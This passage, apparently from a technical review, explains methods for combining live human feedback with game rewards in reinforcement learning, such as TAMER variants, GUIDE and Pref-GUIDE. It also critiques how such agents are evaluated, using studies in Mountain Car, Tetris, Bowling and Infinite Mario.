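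The gains were in final performance as well as learning speed. Even with twice as many attempts, Sarsa agents ended up needing about 99 or 103 steps to reach the goal, depending on their settings, and almost all the successful combinations did better. With the best trainer's model, however, only action biasing and control sharing collected more reward over the 500 attempts than an agent that simply followed the model, because the other methods lost too much early on.

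The agent's initial action values also mattered. The agent loses a point at every step in Mountain Car, so values that start at 0 can only fall. If the reward model steers the agent towards a good action and that action's value drops to −20, an untried bad action still at 0 looks better. Nearly every method worked better when the values started at about −120, slightly below the score for good play, because a good action's value then rises when the agent tries it. Sarsa without a reward model did better with values that started at 0, so a programmer who adds a reward model to a working agent may have to change its other settings too.

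Knox and Stone's second study, *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (2012), tested the four successful methods on Mountain Car and on cart pole, where the agent moves a cart to balance a pole. Action biasing and control sharing were again the best. In both games they beat Sarsa alone and the TAMER agent alone, in total reward and in final performance. They were also less sensitive to the choice of β. Reward shaping made no significant difference in cart pole, even with the best β tested.

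They concluded that the reward model should influence which actions the agent tries but not the values it learns. Their evidence comes from two small games and one learning algorithm, and one of them trained the cart pole model. DQN-TAMER later applied the same principle with neural networks.

### Why adding the signals together can mislead

Reward shaping changes what the agent is trying to achieve. In Mountain Car, suppose the reward model predicts +1.5 for each step spent swinging back and forth, and β is 1. Each of those steps earns −1 from the score and +1.5 from the model, a total of +0.5, so the agent gains by never reaching the top. This loop is called a positive circuit. If β shrinks by 2% per attempt, the total becomes negative after 21 attempts, but by then the agent has learned action values that it has to correct. Reward shaping still helped in Knox and Stone's Mountain Car experiments,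 so the problem isn't inevitable.

Action biasing avoids this. Suppose the agent has learned from the score that pushing left is worth −70 and pushing right −72, while the predicted feedback is −0.5 for left and +1 for right. With β = 10, the totals are −75 and −62, so the agent pushes right. It then updates the value of that push using only the score. If pushing right turns out to be worth −60, the agent keeps choosing it after the trainer's influence has gone. If −72 was correct, the agent goes back to pushing left once β falls below 1.33, which takes 100 attempts. The trainer's mistake delays the agent but doesn't change its final behaviour.

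A designer can also make the bonus the difference between ratings of successive states. These differences cancel around a loop, so the agent can't exploit the bonus by going in circles. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that, under a few assumptions, a fixed bonus is certain to preserve the best policy only if it has this form. Knox and Stone attempted such a bonus with state-based shaping, but it had little effect. They suggest that feedback shows which action is better in a given state but contains little information about which states are better. This fits the failure of their state-only model in Tetris. But trainers may also have adapted their feedback to a TAMER agent, which couldn't have used information about states.

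Bahrpeyma also classes COACH and policy shaping as guidance that acts outside the reward. Designers still add feedback to the score because this method is simple and works with almost any learning algorithm.

### Letting the trainer return

In the first study, the trainer had finished before the agent started learning from the score. But a trainer may want to step in later, when the agent gets stuck. A β that shrinks on a fixed schedule would by then be too small to help. If β were large everywhere, the reward model would also influence the agent in situations the trainer had never judged.

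Knox and Stone solved this by making β depend on where the trainer has recently given feedback. Each feature has a trace, a number between 0 and 1. While training is switched on, the trace rises whenever the feature is active, and while it is off, the trace shrinks. The influence of the reward model is then

$$\beta = c\,\frac{\sum_i e_i f_i}{\sum_i f_i}$$

where eᵢ is the trace of feature i, fᵢ is the feature's value and c is a constant. For action biasing in Mountain Car, c was 100. If two features are active, with values of 0.8 and 0.2 and traces of 1 and 0.5, β is 90. In an area where the traces have fallen to 0.05, β is 5, and the agent relies mostly on what it has learned from the score.

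One author trained agents either from the beginning or after 20 attempts of learning from the score alone (25 in cart pole). All the trained groups collected more reward than Sarsa, although each had only three runs, too few for a significance test. Training from the beginning gave the most reward over a whole run. But when Knox and Stone compared the same number of attempts after human training began, agents that had already learned from the score did better in three of four comparisons and about equally well in the fourth, so a trainer who arrives late has no reason to restart the agent.

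### GUIDE: adding a continuous rating to a sparse score

*GUIDE*, by Lingyu Zhang and colleagues, adds feedback directly to the reward. It works as follows:

1. The trainer holds the mouse pointer over a scale from −1 to 1 and moves it as their opinion changes. The program reads a rating at every decision the agent makes.
2. The program moves each rating back in time, by two seconds in Bowling and one second in the other games, to allow for the trainer's delay.
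3. It adds the rating to the game's own reward: r = r_human + r_game.
4. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a standard algorithm for continuous actions, learns from the sum. The discount factor γ is 0.99.
5. Meanwhile, a second network learns to predict the trainer's ratings from the states and actions. The program keeps one in five recorded trajectories out of this network's training to check for overfitting.
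6. When the trainer leaves, the network's predictions replace the ratings, and DDPG continues to learn.

A constant stream of ratings with a fixed delay is simpler than spreading each key press over a window of recent actions. But Zhang and colleagues chose the delays by trying the games themselves and used the same delay for all trainers. If a trainer takes a second longer to respond than the researchers did, most of that trainer's ratings will be assigned to the wrong steps.

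GUIDE looks far ahead and adds up praise, which could create positive circuits in a game without a time penalty. The scoring in two of its three games, Find Treasure and Hide-and-Seek, happens to rule them out. Each step subtracts a point, and reaching the target earns 10. Since a rating can't exceed +1, an ordinary step earns at most 0 in total, while the last step earns at least 9. No loop can therefore have a positive total, provided the network's predictions also stay between −1 and 1. Bowling has a fixed number of rolls, so the agent can't prolong the game to collect more praise.

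The ratings can still change which route is best. Ignoring discounting, a five-step route that the trainer rates −1 at every step is worth −4 + 10 − 5 = 1, while a 15-step route rated +1 at every step is worth −14 + 10 + 15 = 11. Knox and Stone let the trainer's influence fade so that the score would eventually correct such errors, but GUIDE keeps adding the predicted ratings after the trainer leaves.

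### Fifty trainers and three games

Fifty adults who knew nothing about the algorithm or the games trained GUIDE agents. In Find Treasure and Hide-and-Seek, the agent sees only the parts of the maze it has already explored, and each attempt lasts at most 15 seconds. Zhang and colleagues report that participants gave feedback for ten minutes in each game and that the agents then trained for ten minutes on predicted ratings, but *Pref-GUIDE*, which uses the data from this study, reports five minutes of feedback for Bowling.

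Two of the four baselines, DDPG and soft actor-critic, learned from the score alone. The other two were a continuous-action version of Deep TAMER and a DDPG agent with an extra reward written by experts. That reward encouraged the agent to explore until the target came into view and then approach it.

| GUIDE compared with | Bowling | Find Treasure and Hide-and-Seek |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG without a trainer | Slightly better | Success rate up to 30% higher |
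| Deep TAMER | About equal | Success rate up to 50% higher |
| DDPG with the expert reward | Not tested | Below it, but closer with the best-scoring trainers |

The percentages, which are probably percentage points, come from the 15 trainers who scored highest on cognitive tests. With all 50 trainers, GUIDE's lead over Deep TAMER was up to 40 points. GUIDE also matched the performance of the agents without trainers in half the time. *Training AI through Human Interactions Instead of Datasets* (2024), an announcement from Duke University's Pratt School of Engineering, gives the 30% as a gain over other human-guided methods, but in the paper it is the gain over DDPG.

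The comparison with DDPG is good evidence that live ratings help when the score is sparse. Part of the benefit seems to come from exploration. After two minutes of feedback, GUIDE agents uncovered the maze faster than DDPG agents, although the two groups explored about equally well by the end of training.

The lead over Deep TAMER is harder to interpret, because the Deep TAMER agents received key presses instead of continuous ratings, didn't use the score and were myopic. Any of these differences could explain the lead. To show that continuous ratings are better, Zhang and colleagues would have needed an agent that added ordinary key presses to the score.

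There is also little direct evidence that the predicted ratings are useful. The paper shows the network's predictions for two unseen four-step stretches of play. The predictions were all negative in one stretch and all positive in the other. The expert reward had the same sign on seven of the eight steps, so the predictions distinguished good play from bad. But they varied by no more than 0.14 within a stretch, while the expert reward varied by several points. The network seems to have learned to rate a stretch as a whole, which gives the agent little help in choosing individual actions. A baseline that continued training on the game's score alone after the trainer left would have shown how much the predictions add.

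### Who trained the better agents

Before training, each person took six short tests of abilities, including reacting quickly, predicting how a ball will move and rotating shapes mentally. On average, the 15 people with the highest overall scores trained better agents than the full group did. Scores for mental rotation and a related test of fitting shapes together were the strongest predictors of how well the agents performed overall, and people with fast reactions trained better Hide-and-Seek agents. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern with Deep TAMER in *CREW*, but warned against drawing general conclusions from it.

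The paper on GUIDE reports a significant overall relationship (p = 0.001), but the strength of the relationship is unknown because the printed correlation coefficient is 7.522, and correlations can't exceed 1. With six tests and three games, a few relationships would also look significant by chance.

The link between trainers' reaction time and their results in Hide-and-Seek is plausible because GUIDE assumes the same one-second delay for everyone. If slow trainers do worse because their ratings are matched to the wrong steps, measuring each person's delay would help more than selecting trainers with fast reactions. Neither study tested this.

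Trainers don't have to play well, but the test results suggest they have to follow what is happening on the screen, which is harder in a maze than in Bowling.

### Pref-GUIDE: turning ratings into comparisons

GUIDE's second network learns to reproduce the trainer's ratings, so it has the same problem as TAMER if the trainer's standards change. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Zhengran Ji and Boyuan Chen looked for this in the recorded ratings by using an image-recognition network to place similar clips of play close together on a map. In Find Treasure and Hide-and-Seek, neighbouring clips often had very different ratings. The pattern was weaker in Bowling, where the screen changes less.

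They also picked eight clips per game from one trainer and, for each one, found the most similar clip at least 100 time steps away. Many of these pairs looked nearly identical but had very different ratings. This is good evidence that the ratings were inconsistent, but it doesn't show that the trainers' standards drifted, because careless mouse movements or badly matched delays would produce the same inconsistency.

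Ji and Chen assume that a trainer's standards stay roughly constant for five seconds. They replace the ratings with comparisons between clips from the same five-second window. Each window contains ten consecutive clips, which form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. If two ratings differ by less than 5% of the full scale, or 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, the pair counts as a tie. Otherwise the clip with the higher rating wins, whatever the size of the difference.

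Take an invented window from Find Treasure:

| Clips | What the agent does | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Explores a new corridor | 0.21, 0.25, 0.22 |
| 4–6 | Pushes against a wall | −0.32, −0.40, −0.35 |
| 7 | Turns away from the wall | −0.20 |
| 8–10 | Heads for the treasure | 0.62, 0.66, 0.70 |

The three clips of exploring differ by at most 0.04, so their three pairs are ties. The three pairs at the wall and the three on the way to the treasure are also ties, which makes nine in total. One clip wins in each of the other 36 pairs, including the pair in which clip 7 beats clip 4 by 0.12.

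The new reward model, r, learns from these results through the Bradley–Terry formula, a standard model of comparisons:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}$$

If the model gives clip 9 a reward of 0.2 and clip 5 a reward of 0.5, it predicts a 43% chance that clip 9 wins. Since clip 9 did win, the update raises its reward and lowers clip 5's. A tie has a target of 50%, which pulls the two rewards together.

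If the trainer becomes stricter and later rates the same ten clips 0.5 lower, the results of all 45 comparisons between them stay the same. A network trained to predict the ratings themselves would have to output something between +0.70 and +0.20 for clip 10. The ten-clip windows overlap, so the program compares each new clip with the nine before it. At two clips a second, ten minutes of feedback gives 1,200 ratings and about 10,800 different comparisons, although the comparisons don't contain nine times as much information as the ratings.

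### What the comparisons leave out

The method assumes that the trainer's standards don't change within a window. A slow change does little harm. If the trainer's ratings for the same behaviour fall by 0.5 over five minutes, they fall by less than 0.01 in a window, well below the limit for a tie. But if the trainer suddenly decides that exploring is no longer good enough, comparisons across that moment may be reversed.

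Short windows also make timing more important. If a trainer reacts a second later than the program assumes, each rating goes to a clip two places too late. In the example, the clips that approach the wall would then win some comparisons they should lose. Comparing a good minute with a bad one would be far less sensitive to this delay, but the trainer's standards could change between the two minutes.

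The model learns very little from steady praise. If the trainer holds the pointer at 0.8 for 30 seconds, every comparison between clips from that period is a tie, and the model learns only that the clips are about equally good. A network trained on the ratings themselves would learn that the clips are all good.

Comparisons also leave the zero point of the reward undefined, because adding 2 to every reward doesn't change the probabilities. This matters if the agent adds the predictions to the score in a game that ends at a goal. If ordinary steps have a predicted reward above 1, they outweigh the one-point time penalty, and circuits with a positive total reward become possible again. A programmer should therefore shift and rescale the predictions before adding them to the score.

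### Pooling the trainers by vote

Ji and Chen call the method described so far Pref-GUIDE Individual because it fits one model to each trainer. Their second version, Pref-GUIDE Voting, takes a vote from each of the 50 trainers' models on every pair of clips. A vote for clip A counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a vote for clip B as 0. With 30 votes for A, 12 ties and 8 votes for B, the average is (30 + 6) / 50 = 0.72. A final model then learns from these averages, so a narrow majority has less effect than a clear one.

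All the agents started from the point they had reached when their trainers left. They then trained for another 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in each of the other games.

| Method | With the 15 highest-scoring trainers | With all 50 trainers |
|---|---|---|
| Pref-GUIDE Individual | Significantly better than GUIDE in all three games | Slightly worse than GUIDE in Find Treasure |
| Pref-GUIDE Voting | Best in all three games | Best in all three games |

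In Find Treasure and Hide-and-Seek, the voting version also beat the agents that used the expert reward, whose performance the GUIDE paper had treated as an upper limit. The expert reward combined exploration with distance to the target, and in a maze, moving closer to the target may lead to a dead end. The result therefore doesn't mean that the trainers' judgement was better than any reward an expert could write.

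Ji and Chen blame the Find Treasure result on poor feedback from some trainers. Comparisons could make this worse, since carelessly moving the pointer by 0.15 counts as much as deliberately moving it from −1 to 1. Agents performed worse when either the five-second windows or the rule for ties was removed. The window result is better evidence for the assumption of short-term consistency than the map of similar clips, because it shows that comparisons across the whole session were less useful.

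The voting version had much more feedback than GUIDE. In Find Treasure, its reward model used 500 minutes of feedback from 50 people, while each GUIDE model used ten minutes from one person. A fairer comparison is with a single model trained on everyone's data. That model did better than voting in Bowling but worse in the two maze games, where trainers were more likely to disagree about similar clips. Voting therefore seems to be a good way to combine feedback from trainers who use different scales, but it requires more than one trainer.

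The 15 trainers who scored lowest on the cognitive tests make up 30% of the group and supplied between 29% and 30% of the winning votes in each game. The 15 who scored highest supplied about 30% to 31%. If the two groups' models agreed with the majority almost equally often, the lower-scoring trainers may have been nearly as good at telling which of two clips was better. Their agents might have done worse for other reasons, such as late ratings during live training.

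### Work from 2026

Researchers still use both ways of combining the signals. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a learned human reward, multiplied by a fixed weight, to the environment reward and compares the result with training on the environment reward alone. Its reward model learns from people's preferences and their stated reasons for them. These reasons could supply information that Pref-GUIDE's comparisons lack about what made one clip better.

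*OHP-RL* (2026), a method for robots that handle objects, uses human input to change the policy directly. When a person takes over from the robot, the algorithm treats the person's action as better than the one they rejected. It moves the policy towards the person's action and away from the rejected one, while the robot continues to learn from its ordinary reward. A learned gate sets how strongly the preference counts in each state, a role similar to that of the traces in Knox and Stone's 2012 method. Unlike a trainer who only rates actions, the person has to be able to control the robot.

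## Judging the trained agent and published scores

An agent can do what its trainer wants, score well or learn quickly, and evidence for one of these isn't evidence for the others. For example, a trainer might teach a Mario agent to collect mushrooms in a version of the game where mushrooms earn no points. The better the agent learns this, the lower it may score. The experiments in earlier sections differ in which of these three outcomes they tested.

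| Experiment | Measurement | Claim tested |
|---|---|---|
| Knox and Stone's Tetris agents | Lines cleared in the first few games | Learns quickly |
| Warnell and colleagues' Bowling agents | Score within 15 minutes, compared with the trainers' own scores | Learns quickly and scores well |
| Cederborg and colleagues' Pac-Man agents | Average score over 1,000 games of learning | Learns quickly |
| MacGlashan and colleagues' robot | Success at five behaviours the trainer had in mind | Does what the trainer wants |
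| GUIDE's second network | Predicted ratings for unseen play | Predicts the trainer's feedback |

The Pac-Man experiment tests only how quickly agents learn, because every agent eventually found the best policy, with or without a teacher. An average over all 1,000 games is higher for agents that found it sooner.

Game scores can't establish whether an agent does what its trainer wants. In a more direct test, trainers would choose their own goals. After training, each trainer would watch pairs of clips, one from their own agent and one from another trainer's agent with a similar score, without knowing which was which. If a trainer preferred their own agent in 28 of 40 pairs, they probably taught it something that the score doesn't measure. Chance alone would produce a result at least that high less than 1% of the time.

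### Testing a frozen agent

The following procedure measures score and learning speed:

1. Before training, set aside test games with random seeds that nobody uses for training or tuning.
2. Save a copy of the agent every few minutes and at the end of the session.
3. Freeze each copy so that it can't learn any more, and let it play the test games without a trainer.
4. Report each trainer's result separately, including those of trainers who gave up.
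5. Add up all the time the trainer spent, including practice.
6. Compare methods at equal trainer time, at equal numbers of game steps and at the level where each stops improving.

Testing a Tetris agent takes many games because a player's scores vary so much. Thiery and Scherrer's formula gives a margin of error of 20% for 100 games and 10% for 400. But more games can't make up for too few trainers. If nine people train one agent each, playing 400 games per agent measures those nine agents precisely but leaves it unclear how well a tenth person's agent would play.

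Karalus and Lindner (2021), in *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations*, tested their frozen agents on the same ten seeds, so every version faced the same easy and hard starts. They summarised learning speed with the optimality gap, the agent's average shortfall from a perfect score over all of training, which is 0 for a perfect agent and 1 for a random one. An agent that jumps straight to 80% of a perfect score and stays there has a gap of 0.2. An agent that climbs steadily from 0 to 100% has a gap of 0.5 even though its final score is higher, so a paper that reports the gap should also report the final score.

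Practice time can change a comparison considerably. The published Tetris scores came after two practice runs, and the Bowling trainers had practised for ten minutes before their 15 minutes of feedback.

### Three comparisons, two winners

Suppose a programmer compares two methods for the same game. With method A, the trainer judges single actions live, and the agent takes 20 actions a second. With method B, the trainer compares short clips while the agent plays in a simulator at five times that speed.

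| Comparison | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| After 10 minutes of the trainer's time | 100 points | 70 points |
| After 60,000 game steps | 110 points | 70 points |
| Final level | 110 points | 180 points |

Method B reaches 60,000 steps in ten minutes, while method A takes 50 minutes. A is better for a trainer who has only ten minutes or whose robot wears out with every step. B is better if the agent will be in use for years.

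The comparison in the first row also depends on how much practice trainers need. If they need ten minutes to get used to A's keys and no practice for B, the fair comparison is with B after 20 minutes, when B might score 105 and beat A.

### Mario at the museum

The largest test of TAMER took place at the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, where 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 trained agents to play Infinite Mario, a version of Super Mario Bros. *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward* (Li, Hung and Whiteson, 2015) reported the first results. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) analysed the same visitors in more detail, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

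Visitors came in groups of up to four, usually families or friends. Each person trained an agent with key presses for up to 15 minutes, without any practice. The agent had 12 actions. It gained 100 points for finishing a level and 1 for each coin or dead monster, and lost 10 points for dying and 0.01 points every time step. The researchers saved the agents' policies during training and tested each one on 20 games.

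The study excluded 63 people, some because they misunderstood the instructions or alternated between the two keys at random. Excluding them makes sense for studying how people teach, but the results may look better than a product designer should expect from ordinary users.

The final scores of the remaining 498 agents fell into three clusters, one for each level of the game. An average is misleading for scores like these. If half the agents score 0 and half score 100, the average is 50, but no agent scores near 50.

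All the trainers saw a graph of their agent's past scores. Some also saw a leaderboard with the rest of their group's scores, and some were told the agent would learn from their facial expressions, although it never did. In the 2015 analysis, trainers who saw the leaderboard had slightly better agents, but the differences weren't significant (p = 0.30 and p = 0.21). The effect sizes were 0.04 and 0.05, on a scale where 0.1 counts as small.

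Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward*, reported a significant benefit from competition (p = 0.035), which was largest for the best trainers. According to the 2020 paper, the analysis also took into account the highest level each agent usually reached. Training affects that level, so sorting agents by it can create or hide differences between the groups. The evidence that competition helps is therefore weak. The 2016 paper also found that asking for facial expressions led to worse agents among female trainers, especially girls under 13, but with so many possible subgroups this could be due to chance.

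The comparison with autonomous agents used agents trained by the first author, not by the visitors. In ten training runs on the easiest level, these agents averaged 120 points after 12 attempts. Ordinary Sarsa took about 500 attempts to reach a similar score, and a hierarchical version took about 50. After 300 attempts, the hierarchical version reached 149 points, which is close to the best possible score. TAMER learned fastest, with an expert trainer, but ended with a lower score than the hierarchical version.

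The visitors' agents' scores rose quickly at first and then fell. According to Li and colleagues, they fell because trainers moved on from teaching Mario to run right to teaching more complex behaviour, such as picking up mushrooms. To teach this, they had to make Mario stop and turn back, which lowered the score. We can't tell from the falling scores whether the trainers were getting the behaviour they wanted.

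The researchers also retrained the agents on the recorded play, keeping only whether each feedback signal was positive or negative. Scores recovered from the dip with the original key presses, but not when the strength of the feedback was left out. This is a reason not to count all praise as +1, but the evidence is indirect because the retrained agents couldn't choose their own actions and get new feedback on them.

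In a similar test, a neural network predicted from the trainer's face whether each feedback signal was positive or negative. It was right 66% of the time for trainers who had neither a leaderboard nor instructions about their facial expressions, and 78% for those who had both. In the group with both, agents that learned from these predictions scored about 10 points, compared with about 20 for agents that learned from the actual signals. In the other groups, agents that learned from the predictions did little better than agents that learned from random feedback.

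### Feedback or demonstration

Few studies have compared single-action feedback with demonstration directly. In *Understanding Human Teaching Modalities in Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Knox, Taylor and Stone describe a pilot study in which 16 undergraduates taught agents by both methods, practicing each one first. All of them taught cart pole, and 13 finished Mountain Car. Both methods used the same simple learner, which looks up the most similar recorded examples. After each teaching episode, the researchers froze the policy and tested it on 1,000 episodes.

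Demonstration did better in both games, but most students taught by feedback first. When students used each method second, the two did about equally well. In cart pole, only two students had taught by demonstration first, so this comparison is very uncertain. Preparation may matter more for feedback, because pressing keys to judge a game is unfamiliar, unlike pressing them to control one. After 11 students had finished, the researchers started telling people to give feedback often, and the results of both methods improved. The better-prepared trainers in Knox and Stone's earlier Mountain Car experiment had also come much closer to matching demonstration.

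The study was too small for significance tests, and Knox and colleagues concluded that neither method is better in general. They also suspected that trainers should be able to do a new task, or at least watch someone do it well, before they teach it by feedback. This would limit one of the main attractions of teaching by feedback, that the trainer doesn't need the skill being taught.

In the frozen tests, agents taught by feedback played at least as well after teaching as during it, while agents taught by demonstration usually played worse than the person they had copied. A trainer who gives feedback watches the agent make mistakes, but someone demonstrating the task doesn't see what it has failed to learn. In Atari Bowling, feedback also led to much higher scores than imitation, although those results came from separate experiments with different people.

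The two methods can also work together. In *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (2019), Li, Gomez and colleagues gave an agent one demonstration of a 30-cell maze and derived an initial reward model from it, which the trainer then corrected with feedback. This agent needed less feedback to learn the shortest route than one that started without a demonstration. At γ = 0, the share of negative feedback fell from 82% to 70%, so the trainer spent less of the session correcting mistakes. Training always continued until the agent had found the best route, so the experiment measures the trainer's effort, not the final score. One of the researchers did all the training, ten times per setting, and knew which agent had seen the demonstration.

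### What simulated trainers leave out

Human trainers are expensive, so many researchers test their methods with a program instead. Karalus and Lindner first trained an agent on each game's reward until it could solve the game, then used its policy to judge the learner's actions. They could set how often the program gave feedback and how much of it was random. With this program as the trainer, Deep TAMER learned faster when negative feedback came with a correction, such as which action would have been better. This shows that the algorithm can use corrections, but the experiment did not test whether people would give good ones in time.

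Random errors in simulated feedback are a poor imitation of human errors. In *Policy Shaping from Simulated Critique in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies*, Sahni, Harrison and colleagues (2016) mention people who press the wrong button, look away from the screen or judge actions they only imagine the agent will take. A typical simulated trainer also doesn't praise too much or raise its standards as the agent improves, as a person might. *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018) adds that a program never gets frustrated with the agent or confused by its actions. *Modeling Variation in Human Feedback with User Inputs* (Huang, Aronson and Short, 2024) describes the usual simulated teacher as giving dense feedback without errors.

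A simulated trainer can still be worse than a person. In the Pac-Man experiment, people's feedback raised the agents' average scores at least twice as much as the simulated trainer's did, although Cederborg and colleagues had expected the simulated trainer to do better. A researcher who had tested only the simulated trainer would have badly underestimated how much policy shaping gains from human feedback.

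They attributed this to the program's preference for a single winning strategy. *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found the same pattern in Pac-Man and gave the same explanation. But the program gave no feedback on moves it had never encountered while learning to play, so the amount of feedback may also have mattered.

Sahni and colleagues tested the explanation with several simulated teachers in small grid worlds. In one grid, two routes to the goal were equally short, but pits lined one of them. Agents learned more slowly from a teacher that approved of both routes than from one that approved only of the risky route, the opposite of what we would expect if broad standards help. With the risky-route teacher, the agents' average reward was no longer significantly below the best possible after about 109 episodes, compared with 177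 for the other teacher. The narrower teacher left the agent with less to explore. The Pac-Man result may therefore depend on the game, or on which strategy was built into the program.

Other studies found smaller differences between people and programs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Feedback in a Human-Robot Environment* (2020), agents taught by people and agents taught by a program didn't differ significantly (p = 0.40). When Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons between clips, human answers ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. Human answers worked better for teaching a simulated four-legged robot to walk, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

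Simulated trainers are useful for finding bugs and for checking how an algorithm responds to one kind of error at a time. Claims about how well people can teach an agent should be tested with human trainers in a realistic game. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of reward shaping, which all kinds of users could apply in a grid world but which was ineffective in Infinite Mario, even for experts.

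### Tetris and Bowling without a trainer

The autonomous agents in the original TAMER and Deep TAMER papers are no longer a fair standard. In Bowling, where the maximum is 270, the best agents now score far above Deep TAMER's 180 or so. Clark, Evers and Hare (2025), in *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow*, list these scores after 200 million frames:

| Player | Bowling score |
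|---|---|
| Random play | 23 |
| DQN | 30 |
| BTR with RISE | 31 |
| Rainbow | 43 |
| BTR | 47 |
| Human reference | 161 |
| DreamerV3 | 250 |
| MEME | 265 |

Better overall performance on Atari games doesn't always mean a better Bowling score. RISE, which Clark and colleagues propose adding to BTR, raised BTR's overall Atari performance by 35.6% but lowered its Bowling score. In *Test-Time Perturbation Learning with Delayed Feedback for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), two agents built to play many games scored 22 and 24 in Bowling, about the same as random play.

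The amount of training also matters. At 60 frames a second, 200 million frames are more than 900 hours of play, while a Deep TAMER session lasts 15 minutes, or 54,000 frames. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives scores after 10 million frames, about 185 times as much play as a Deep TAMER session. DreamerV3 averaged 101 at that point, and the other four agents scored between 29 and 59. Deep TAMER therefore no longer has the highest final score, but it still needs far less play than these agents.

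From the start, autonomous programs reached a much higher final level in Tetris than agents trained by people, and they can now train faster too. *Bitboard version of Tetris AI* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) lists published averages of 3,000 to 4,900 lines on a half-height board. The paper's own program averaged 3,829 lines after three minutes of training. The TAMER agents, which played on the full-height board, cleared 66 lines in their third game.

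Their program needed 61,440 training samples to reach that level, whereas the TAMER agents had probably made only a few hundred placements by the end of their third game. A fast simulator makes this difference unimportant in Tetris, but a robot that takes a second per action would need 17 hours to collect 61,440 samples.

AI coding agents can also write a Tetris player directly, without a person judging any of its moves. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) had them write programs for a version of the game with only the S and Z pieces. The programs cleared an average of 180 to 223 lines per game over 100 new games, depending on the values the researchers had given the agents. The best published result for this version is 294.8 lines, from a trained neural network. These scores aren't comparable with those from ordinary Tetris, where the other five pieces make it much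 easier to keep the board clear.
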